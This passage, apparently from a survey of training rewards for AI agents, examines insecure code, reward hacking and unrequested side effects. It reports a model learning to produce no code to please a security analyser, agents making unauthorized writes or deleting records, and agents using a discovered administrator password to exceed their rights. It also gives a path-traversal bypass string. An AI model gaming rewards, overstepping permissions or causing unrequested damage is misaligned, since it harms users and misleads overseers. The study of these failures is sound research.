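Some frameworks had a reviewer role, which did not stop the confirmed failures. But the study selected cases where the flaw survived, so it doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers caught. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, so the 16.5% is not an estimate for current agents. Similar insecure solutions appeared in several frameworks, which suggests the shared model or prompts caused many of them.

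Warning the agent about security flaws helps only a little. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of warning, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. The weakness categories come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security flaws.

| Warning to the agent | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Choose likely weaknesses from a list before starting | 50.0% | 14.5% |
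| The actual category of weakness in this task | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been correct and secure stopped working. The researchers suggest the agent may have focused on security and neglected other requirements. Even with the category of weakness available to it, the agent usually failed to write code that was both correct and secure.

Concrete evidence of an attack works better. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) built FALCON, a system that attacks an agent's code. One model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs, without predicting the correct output. FALCON first discards scripts that fake an attack, for example by opening a secret file themselves. It then runs the rest and looks for harmful effects in the execution trace.

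In one experiment, GPT-5.4-mini revised its code over five rounds using feedback from FALCON or one of three other sources. The tasks came from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks, whose own functional and security tests stayed hidden:

| Source of feedback | Change in share that the source judged secure | Change in share that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
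| Static analyser | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model judge reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attack tests with expected outputs written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

An agent that revised its code until it passed the model judge would have reported a large improvement, even though the code did no better on the hidden tests. FALCON's improvement was mostly real, but it was much smaller in large projects. On SusVibes, FALCON raised the share of correct and secure solutions by only three to five percentage points for each of four models. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 20.3% to 25.3%.

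### Static analysers as rewards

An obvious remedy for functional tests that ignore security is to add a security score to the reward. A static analyser is a convenient source for that score because nobody has to write tests for each task. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) used one to train a model to write safer Python. The reward was at first 1 when the analyser found no problem and 0 when it did. The model learned that it could always earn the reward by generating no code.

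They therefore gave full reward only to responses that contained code the analyser considered secure. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because the model should refuse some requests, such as those for malware, and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code. Insecure code still earned 0.

This means a refusal no longer earns as much as secure code, but the model can still have an incentive to refuse. If it would write secure code with probability p, an attempt earns p on average, while a refusal always earns 0.8. Refusing therefore earns a higher average reward on any task where p is below 0.8. PurpCode counters this by also training on ordinary programming problems with tests and on security questions where unnecessary refusals are penalized. The trained model refused harmless requests less often than before, so these other rewards seem to have been strong enough to offset the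 incentive.

A security analyser can also report no flaws in code that doesn't work. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used a reward that gave functional progress a weight of 0.6 and the result from Bandit, a Python security analyser, a weight of 0.4. In the pilot, each model wrote programs for 20 problems. Bandit flagged none of the programs, so they all received the full 0.4 for security, but only one passed any tests. The security term therefore supplied nearly all of each model's average reward, which was 0.40 or 0.41, without distinguishing any program from another.

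Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, argue that static analysers make poor rewards because they recognize a fixed set of weaknesses, run slowly and often need a complete program that compiles. They instead trained a model to detect vulnerabilities, and code it classifies as secure earns 2 points. To prevent the code-writing model from deleting the feature, they subtract 2 points if the code is less than half or more than one and a half times the length of the original model's answer, so an empty file gains nothing. Code with a similar structure to the original answer earns a further bonus.

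Wu and colleagues report that earlier security training often lowered a combined measure of safety and function by 14% to 54%, while their method raised it by about 10%. But their reward is computed without running the program, so a broken program can still score well if it has the right length and structure. On four test collections, the vulnerability detector missed about one in five vulnerable samples, and about four in ten of its warnings were wrong.

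### When the reward rises and security falls

The clearest test of these rewards comes from Le and colleagues. They trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO. Half of the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The other half was a security score from a static analyser (a reward called REAL), a learned scorer (SecCodePRM), FALCON, or a combination of two of these. The researchers then measured how often each trained model wrote code that was both correct and secure on tests outside the reward:

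| Source of the security reward | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned scorer | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON with one of the other two | 52.0% to 57.3% | 70.9% to 77.3% |

Training reward rose steadily for all the models. With the static analyser or the learned scorer, however, the smaller model eventually did worse on the outside tests while its reward kept rising, even though unit tests supplied half of that reward. The training reward alone would not have shown when to stop training.

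Combining the analyser with the learned scorer also didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did. This suggests that evidence from running attacks mattered more than the number of security signals. In training, FALCON lowers the security score only when a fixed rule detects a harmful event in the trace, so harmless code is unlikely to lose reward because a model judge misunderstood it.

FALCON gives code the full security score if no attack succeeds, even if the attacks never properly tested it. It can reuse attacks prepared before training, and Le and colleagues warn that a model may learn to resist those particular attacks. The two models are small, and nobody has yet reported the same comparison for reinforcement learning on large projects, where FALCON helped much less when used as feedback.

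### Generating security tests for training

Few projects have security tests, and those that exist can be too strict because, like some tests in SWE-Bench Pro, they require details of the original repair. To address this in AuraForge, Wang and colleagues have a model describe the effects an attacker must never achieve, list different ways to attempt them, and write tests for those effects. The system accepts the tests only if they distinguish the old vulnerable code from the repaired version.

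They compared these tests with human-written ones on 2,450 working solutions by two recent models, of which 1,815 were vulnerable:

| Result | Human-written tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

The second row matters most when the tests are used as a reward. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, every secure solution failed the human-written tests, so an agent could not have earned the reward by writing any of them. With the generated tests, this happened on four tasks.

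The first row is probably too favourable to both sets of tests. When the two sets agreed on a solution, Wang and colleagues accepted the verdict as correct. They attacked the code to check the verdict only in the 179 cases where the sets disagreed. Code with a flaw that both sets missed was therefore counted as secure.

Wang and colleagues used these tests to select training examples and left reinforcement learning to future work. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate runs that had produced working and secure code. Its share of working solutions on SusVibes rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and its share of working and secure solutions rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Training on runs selected with human-written tests raised these shares to only 22.0% and 4.8%, but those tests covered about half as many tasks.

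Most of the gain came from the model writing more working code. Before training, 16% of its working solutions on SusVibes were secure, compared with 21% after training with the generated tests and 22% after training with the human-written ones. So, at least in Python, the generated tests seem more useful for increasing the supply of training tasks than for making each working solution safer. On a separate set of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, they did better on this measure too, with 23% of working solutions secure against 19%.

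### Can security be tested like any other property?

Defenders of programmatic checks can reply that these failures come from missing tests, and that a program can check security like any other property once someone states it. AuraForge and DualGauge support this argument. Each of DualGauge's security tests specifies an attack and a result the attack must not achieve, and accepts any defence that works. Adding the request for "../../etc/passwd" to the download function's tests would have exposed its flaw.

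But the agent could then pass by removing every "../" from the name before opening the file. An attacker could get past this fix by requesting "....//....//etc/passwd", because removing the two inner copies of "../" leaves "../../etc/passwd". Real tests often miss vulnerabilities because they try too few inputs or routes through the code. In AuraForge's comparison, human-written tests missed 30 vulnerable solutions, 23 of them because the tests tried only one input or one route. Generated tests missed 25, 11 of them for the same reason. Most of the other misses came from tests that never observed the vulnerable behaviour, often because they replaced part of the real program with a stand-in.

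A test that tried many kinds of path, or a formal proof that covered all of them, would give good protection against this weakness. But neither would detect a different one, such as letting any user download another user's reports, unless someone had also stated a requirement that ruled it out. SusVibes, SecureVibeBench and AuraForge all build their tasks from known vulnerabilities. Attacks on old flaws can't reveal new ones, so SecureVibeBench needs its error-prone analyser to look for those.

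Security tests are therefore worth adding to the reward, especially tests that attack the running code. These can teach an agent to avoid known weaknesses without rewarding it for merely avoiding an analyser's warnings. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the tests missed, so a high pass rate on known attacks is weaker evidence that code is secure than a high pass rate on functional tests is that it works in ordinary use.

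## Unrequested changes in runs that complete the task

An agent can do everything a task asks and still change something else. It might send a message twice, or fill in a form field that nobody mentioned. Checks often test the requested result (the postcondition) more thoroughly than what had to stay the same (the frame condition), so a run like this can earn full reward.

Abrich looked for such runs in AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on ServiceNow. Companies use ServiceNow for IT requests and other office work. Both benchmarks already had checks against unrequested changes, but those checks left gaps.

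### A duplicate payment request

The audit adapts mutation testing, in which engineers plant a fault in a program to see whether its tests catch it. Abrich planted faults in runs instead. Each run starts as the benchmark's own reference solution and gets one edit: a missing step, a wrong value or an extra change. A script replays the edited run in a freshly reset environment. In the experiments on extra changes, separate code also inspects the stored data, because some edits do nothing. Liking the same song twice, for example, added no data. A pass counts as a confirmed false positive only if the inspection shows the unwanted effect.

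The duplicate payment request mentioned earlier comes from an AppWorld task in which the agent must send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last call, which created a fourth request and an extra notification. All four of the task's tests still passed.

The tests do cover part of the frame condition. They check which database tables changed, and that the run didn't edit or delete any existing request. But a duplicate only adds a row to a table that was supposed to gain rows. Another test matches the new requests to the expected shares by putting them in a Python dictionary, with the receiver as the key. A dictionary holds one entry per key, so the duplicate overwrites the original. With invented names and amounts:

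```python
new = [("Ana", 32), ("Ben", 32), ("Cleo", 32), ("Cleo", 32)]
dict(new) == {"Ana": 32, "Ben": 32, "Cleo": 32}   # True
len(new) == 3                                     # False
```

The last line is essentially Abrich's repair, an assertion that requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. A task about adding songs to a queue had a similar fault, because its tests compared the songs as sets, which also drop duplicates. The repaired tests for that task require the queue to grow by the right number of songs. Each task comes in three versions, and the repaired tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

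Abrich repeated the last call in 16 task templates. The repeat added data in five, and the existing tests rejected it in three of those and accepted it in the other two. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends counting new records, so the two faulty templates look like oversights rather than a flaw in the benchmark's overall design.

However, a count assertion closes only one gap. Abrich also ran the repaired tests on 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed, and all 13 passed again. In one of these runs, the agent had added the right songs to the queue but had also started playing music, which nobody had asked it to do.

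### Why training would not correct the duplicate

According to Abrich, three published training methods each use 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which contains all three versions of the dinner task. They calculate rewards differently:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| CANOPY | 1 if every test passes |
| Entropy-Preserving RL | Fraction of tests that pass |
| ProCredit | Reward for passing every test, plus credit for progress on tests that failed at the start |

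All three formulas use only test results, so the run with the duplicate earns the same maximum reward as the correct run. Training would therefore neither discourage nor encourage sending duplicates.

Agents sometimes repeat a write because they can't tell whether the first attempt worked, for instance after a timeout. Training would favour resending if it made a pass more likely. An agent that always resends may miss fewer requests than one that gives up, and so pass more often. Looking up the existing requests before resending would work just as well, but this reward gives no credit for the extra step. Nobody has measured whether training favours resending in practice.

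Agents sometimes create duplicate payment requests without being prompted to. Among AppWorld's published baseline runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of these repeated the same call. Six of the 29 left two identical requests in the database. But none of the 89 passing runs contained a repeat. The baseline runs also come from the test tasks, not the dinner task, so they can't show how often an agent would produce the duplicate where it earns a reward.

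Abrich did not train any agents. To settle the question, researchers would need to train one agent on the original tests and another on the repaired ones, with the same computing power, and count the duplicates each produces.

### A warning flag lost on submission

A WorkArena task names only some of a form's fields. The check compares the saved values of those fields with the expected ones. For the other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag when one of them is changed. If the check finds the flag, the reward is 0.

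The flag exists only in that page, and submitting the form loads a new page. Abrich filled in one extra field, submitted the form and then called the check once. All 36 edited runs with complete evidence passed, even though the saved record contained the unwanted value. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result, mostly because a form generated a new serial number each time or the field was hidden or locked.

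BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena tasks, calls the check after every step. This doesn't help if an agent fills in a field and submits the form in a single step. When Abrich's script filled in one field per step, the result depended on the type of field and the order:

| Extra field | When the script filled it | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | 0 |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | 0 |
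| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | 1 |
| None (correct run) | – | 12 | 1 |

Abrich attributes this to timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down list as soon as someone picks an option, but a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves that field. If the script moves from a text field to another field, the page sets the flag and the next check ends the run. If the text field comes last, the cursor leaves it only when the script clicks submit, and the new page erases the flag before the check can read it. In two runs on one drop-down field, the flag remained after submission, and Abrich couldn't explain why.

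The fix is to store the flag outside the page. A copy of the check with this change rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. Other researchers have already trained agents with GRPO on WorkArena tasks that include these forms. They don't say whether the rewards came from checks after every step, but going by Abrich's results, even those checks would have given full reward to some runs with an extra field.

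### How far the audit generalizes

All 42 confirmed false positives in the two benchmarks came from unrequested changes. The checks were much better at catching errors in the requested work, rejecting 252 of 261 runs with a planted omission or wrong value. The other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right default.

Some of this contrast reflects where Abrich looked, because Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the checks' source code. The counts also shouldn't be read as rates. The 36 WorkArena passes come from 12 fields on two kinds of form, and versions of the same task almost always got the same verdict. In AppWorld, the audit covered eight of the 30 training templates and tried only one kind of extra change, repeating the last call.

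A study by Sun (2026), which Abrich summarizes, found a similar weakness. Sun altered the stored data left by correct runs and reran the official checks of three benchmarks (τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld). The checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox. Sun's AppWorld sample contained no collateral changes, so it does not test the finding about duplicates. The two studies used different methods and covered four benchmarks between them, so the weakness is unlikely to be limited to one set of tests, but neither measured how often agents exploit it or trigger it by accident.

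### How often agents do more than they were asked

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Besides goal conditions, each task has an authorization set, which lists the writes (changes to data, or messages sent) that the user has permitted. A program extracts the successful writes W(τ) from a run τ and computes the collateral damage:

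CD(τ) = set(W(τ)) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

The backslash means "except", so CD(τ) contains every write that is in neither set of permitted writes. A_explicit is the task's authorization set. A_implicit covers only marking an email as read when the agent also does something else with it, such as replying.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about a software fault. The authorization set contains a reply to that email. A support ticket about the same fault is also open, and four of the eleven models tested added a comment to it as well as replying. Those runs meet the goal condition, but the comment is collateral damage because it is outside the authorization set. A colleague might welcome the comment, but the user didn't ask for it and may not know it exists.

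Each model attempted every task once:

| Tasks | Runs that satisfied the goal | Of these, runs with an unauthorized write | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 495 | 192 | 38.8% |
| Clear | 1,477 | 60 | 4.1% |
| All | 1,972 | 252 | 12.8% |

The headline figure of 12.8% depends heavily on the ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one, so the authorization set is empty and any write counts as damage. These tasks also have no goal that a run could fail, so every run on them counts as a success. That is an odd label for a run in which the agent guessed the wrong email, which is a real error. For runs that completed a clear request and also did something extra, the relevant figure is 4.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 6.4%.

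Even that figure depends on which writes the task's author counted as authorized. Three people reviewed 106 writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six, the program had flagged a write that most reviewers considered authorized, so the authorization sets are, if anything, a little strict. For about a quarter of the writes, the reviewers reached no majority on whether the user had permitted them.

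DeepSeek V3.2 satisfied the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 caused collateral damage in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A reward based on the goal alone would score the two models nearly the same.

Such a reward could also discourage caution. In a follow-up on 115 of the tasks, GPT-5.4 received an added instruction to ask before sending anything outside the company or changing anything the user hadn't named. The share of runs with collateral damage fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share that satisfied the goal also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. If only the goal earned reward, an agent that learned to ask would be rewarded less often and gain nothing for the damage it avoided.

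Agents can overreach in odder ways than adding an extra comment. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. Asked for a one-time cleanup, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent email filters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to lock down sensitive files, also withdrew public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose. Agents with full instructions took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs on the 24 safety tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. These tasks were designed to elicit unsafe actions, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. On the software common to all six models, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 7%, partly because it refused to act at all in some runs.

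### Damage that cannot be undone

Unlike an unwanted calendar entry, which is easy to remove, a deleted table may be gone for good. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compared how much lasting damage agents caused on different database systems. They gave six small open models access to a fictional shop's data on nine systems. The tasks contained hazards that the instructions didn't mention, such as a staging (test) area that is easy to confuse with the live data. After the agent finished, they ran a recovery drill to try to undo any loss with the system's own features.

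With default settings, the database systems differed more in how much data could be recovered after a mistake than in how much the mistake destroyed. Agents permanently destroyed protected records in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. The MySQL figure may be too high for a real server, because the researchers had cleared the log that might have allowed a recovery.

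More than half of the trials with losses (215 of 392) lost only a backup copy of the orders table. Many of these came from a task that named five tables, not including the backup, as the only ones in use and told the agent to remove anything else. An agent that deletes the backup has followed that instruction exactly, though the owner may well not have wanted it deleted. The count of unrequested damage therefore depends a good deal on how literally one reads the request. Excluding losses of the backup, the default losses ranged from zero on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey, an in-memory system.

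These figures come from small models and cover both failed and successful runs, so they don't give the rate of hidden damage in passing runs. They matter for training because the same careless command can be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another. If a training environment is reset after every run and its check doesn't test for lost records, the agent gets no signal about the difference.

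Restricting the agent's permissions can prevent some damage before any check runs. Kaya and colleagues gave agents accounts with limited rights, following the database vendors' advice where it existed. These accounts eliminated losses of original records on Valkey and Apache Kafka, a messaging system. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the losses barely changed, because an agent whose task requires deleting some rows can also delete the wrong ones. In 24 of 4,032 trials with limited rights, agents found an administrator's password in a table and used it.

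### Comparing the whole state

A count assertion protects against a mistake that somebody has already thought of. Comparing the whole database before and after the run can also catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for 224 tasks on copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Their program lists every record that the run added, deleted or changed. The author of a task writes assertions about the expected changes, each with a count, and names fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The result is

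Pass(τ) = clean(τ) · 1[every assertion holds]

The last factor is 1 if all the assertions are true and 0 otherwise. The term clean(τ) is 1 only if every change is either explained by an assertion or limited to ignored fields. Any change that meets neither condition makes the whole product zero.

A check like this would reject the duplicate payment request because the count would be wrong. It would also reject the run that started playing music, even if nobody had anticipated that an agent might do so. τ-bench's database comparison has the same advantage, although Pysklo and colleagues describe it as checking only the target state.

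The drawback is that task authors must instead foresee every acceptable change. One Agent-Diff task asks the agent to find a time on Saturday evening when a colleague is free and schedule an event then. If she were free all evening, many start times would be correct, and a comparison with a single stored result would reject nearly all of them. Assertions can allow several valid end states by leaving a field open or requiring only that a text contain a certain phrase. But the author has to decide this for each field, and the run still fails if the agent adds a useful record that nobody expected, such as a new folder for the requested files. τ-bench's tasks avoid this problem by having only one correct outcome, but that restriction excludes a lot of ordinary work.

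*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses Thinkingbox, an environment with 507 business tasks, each with its own checks on the final data and on side effects. A run passes only if it satisfies all of its task's checks. When an agent enrols a new employee in the remaining onboarding courses, for example, the run fails if it creates a duplicate enrolment or closes a support ticket too early. The agent can take any route to the right result. Li and colleagues use the verdict as a training reward and report that the trained agents were competitive with leading models. However, a separate program for each task extracts the side effects, so the checks can catch only those that the program extracts.

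Where a full comparison is impractical, a check can cover a sample of records. In the database experiment, every fiftieth live record carried a legal hold and was identified by a code computed from its original contents, so a task could add a new field without appearing to have altered the record. Sampling is more likely to catch bulk damage than small mistakes. A run that deletes 200 random records has about a 98% chance of hitting at least one with a legal hold, but a run that deletes one record has a 2% chance.

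### Listing the permitted writes

An authorization set handles multiple valid outcomes better because it permits writes without requiring them. A permitted write is optional unless the goal conditions require it. In the scheduling example, the author could permit a new event on that calendar and write a goal condition that accepts any free time.

SABench examines the writes an agent makes as well as their final result. If an agent cancels a series of meetings by mistake and then recreates it exactly, the calendar may look the same as before. A comparison of states could then pass the run even though everyone invited received a cancellation, whereas the list of writes still includes the mistaken cancellation.

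But SABench's formula can miss a repeated write, because it turns the writes into a set and describes each one by the tool, the action, the target and the names of the changed fields. Two replies to the same email therefore become a single entry. If the user authorized one reply, the formula as written counts no damage from the second, for much the same reason that AppWorld's dictionary hides the duplicate payment request. Counting how many times each write occurs would fix this.

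A program can apply an authorization set consistently. Deciding what belongs in the set is harder, because only a person can judge whether "respond to the client" also permits a note on the ticket, or whether "remove anything else" includes the backup.

### Charging for side effects

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward instead of failing the run:

R′ = R − λ · d

Here d measures how much disturbance the run caused, and λ sets how heavily that disturbance is penalized. Abrich suggests that a whole-state comparison could supply d. Older work on AI safety tried to define d without a list of permitted changes. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in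 *Conservative agency via attainable utility preservation*, penalize changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

Comparing with inaction has a practical advantage because an email that arrives on its own during the run doesn't count against the agent. A penalty on lost reachability also falls most heavily on irreversible damage, much as the database experiment counted only losses that survived a recovery drill. But both methods come from small grid worlds and fit office software poorly. If the user asks the agent to delete a file permanently, the penalty applies to the requested work, because the deletion is irreversible. A duplicate payment request leaves almost every state reachable, so the penalty for it would probably be very small.

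The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose three runs in a GRPO group of eight pass, and one of the three makes an unrequested change. With a penalty of 0.2, the two clean passes get an advantage of +1.43 and the pass with the unrequested change still gets +0.99, so training continues to make it more likely. Its advantage becomes negative only when the penalty exceeds about 0.71. If all eight runs pass and one makes an unrequested change, that run gets −2.65 however small the penalty is, just as the size of the efficiency bonus made no difference when every run passed. A small penalty therefore works mainly on tasks the agent has already mastered, and does little on hard tasks where passes are rare.

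Agent-Diff's rule avoids this by giving any run with an unexplained change a score of zero. But a run that completes the task and adds a stray comment then scores the same as one that does nothing or one that wipes the database. In ClawsBench's safety tasks, Li and colleagues give doing nothing a score of 0, safe completion up to 1, and irreversible harm as low as −1. An agent trained on such a scale would have a reason to stop when it is unsure, provided the task's author had listed the harm.

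## Maintainability of code that passes its tests

Unit tests check only what code does now. Maintainability is how easily someone can change the code later, so poor maintainability mostly affects whoever works on the code next. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one takes an hour to extend and the other takes a week.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of programming tasks that grow step by step, gives the example of a tool that searches source files. The tool first has to support only Python, then also JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it at each step, whereas keeping language-specific code in one place makes new languages fairly easy to add. Both first versions can pass the first tests and earn the same reward. *The Verification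 Horizon* lists this as an unsolved problem for training, since one instruction often has many valid solutions and a pass-or-fail reward can't rank them.

### Maintainers' decisions on passing patches

Maintainers have to keep working with the code they merge, so their decisions reflect qualities that the tests don't check. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared maintainers' decisions with test results. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

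METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a pull request. They reviewed the code as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks, because the code was an old version. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, since the agents hadn't been told to write any.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because the human patches all pass the tests.

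On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches about as often as they reject the human ones. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. But a second measure gave a similar result. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%, so many of the rejected ones needed little more work. When METR counted every patch that scored at least 80% as a success, the agents' adjusted scores were still only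 about half their test scores.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly fix the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch fixes the issue but damages something else.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

The first two are functional errors, which better tests could catch. Only the third concerns maintainability, so maintainability accounts for just part of the 24-point gap.

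The mix of reasons for failure also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

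Test scores also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates. METR treats this as weak evidence, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best available at release.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise it, whereas human developers usually improve a pull request after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and the newest of these models is now more than a year old. The lack of revision matters less for understanding what training rewards, because an outcome reward usually goes to the patch as the agent first submits it, before any review.

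METR had found a larger gap in a small study in August 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests themselves. They judged that none could be merged without further work, including the four that had passed the tests. They found these problems:

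| Problem | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Except for flaws in core functionality, the problems were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones. This is weak evidence because only four patches passed, but it fits the idea that passing is a poor indicator of a patch's other qualities. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers took to resolve the issues from scratch.

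The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. All four passing patches in the earlier study lacked adequate tests, a fault that the maintainers in the later study had to ignore. Some of the other faults are easy for a program to detect. A linter, which checks code against style rules, finds formatting errors, and a type checker finds many type errors. Both could be part of a reward. Deciding whether the documentation is helpful or the design is brittle is much harder to automate.

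### What happens at the next change

A maintainer who rejects a patch for poor quality is predicting that it will cause trouble later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested that prediction by making the next change. They started with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They emptied the functions involved in the task and had an agent write them again from a description.
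2. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test of the existing behaviour and did not already resolve the issue.
3. An agent using the same model then tried to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human original.

Testing four models on four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. In 12 of them, agents resolved fewer issues when building on agent-written code. They resolved more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was about 13 points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest rise was 6.2 points, but this was a single task in a comparison with only 16. The average drop was about four points for bug fixes and eight for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

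Each agent made only one attempt from each starting point, so some of these differences are due to chance. Across all the comparisons, though, the agent succeeded from only one starting point in 454 cases, and in 64% of those it was the human code.

The odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the original, for instance by returning a default value where the original raised an error. The existing tests did not catch these differences, so both versions had passed. Standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length did not predict which version would lead to success, and all the predictors together explained only a small part of the outcomes.

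These differences also make the result harder to interpret. The tests for the second task come from the human project and may depend on details of the original code that no earlier test covered, so the agent's version could fail because it differs from the original, not because it is harder to change. A model judge traced the failing test to such a difference in about a fifth of the cases it examined, so this may account for part of the gap. In either case, the first set of tests did not cover something that mattered to the next developer.

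### Agents that keep extending their own code

Real projects change many times, and SlopCodeBench simulates this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new instruction and the code it wrote for the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose its own design. The agent can't see the tests.

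Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of deterioration. The first, which they call structural erosion, happens when an agent keeps adding logic to functions that are already complicated. They give each function f a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each "if" or loop. SLOC is the number of source lines, and taking its square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10.

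Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, so the ten together also have a mass of 200, and erosion is 0.5. If a developer splits the large function into several with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion falls to zero, although the program does the same thing.

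The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Orlanski and colleagues applied both measures to the work of 15 models and to 473 open-source Python projects:

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

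Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' histories. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. For each of the program's seven command-line options, the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches instead of using a single helper function.

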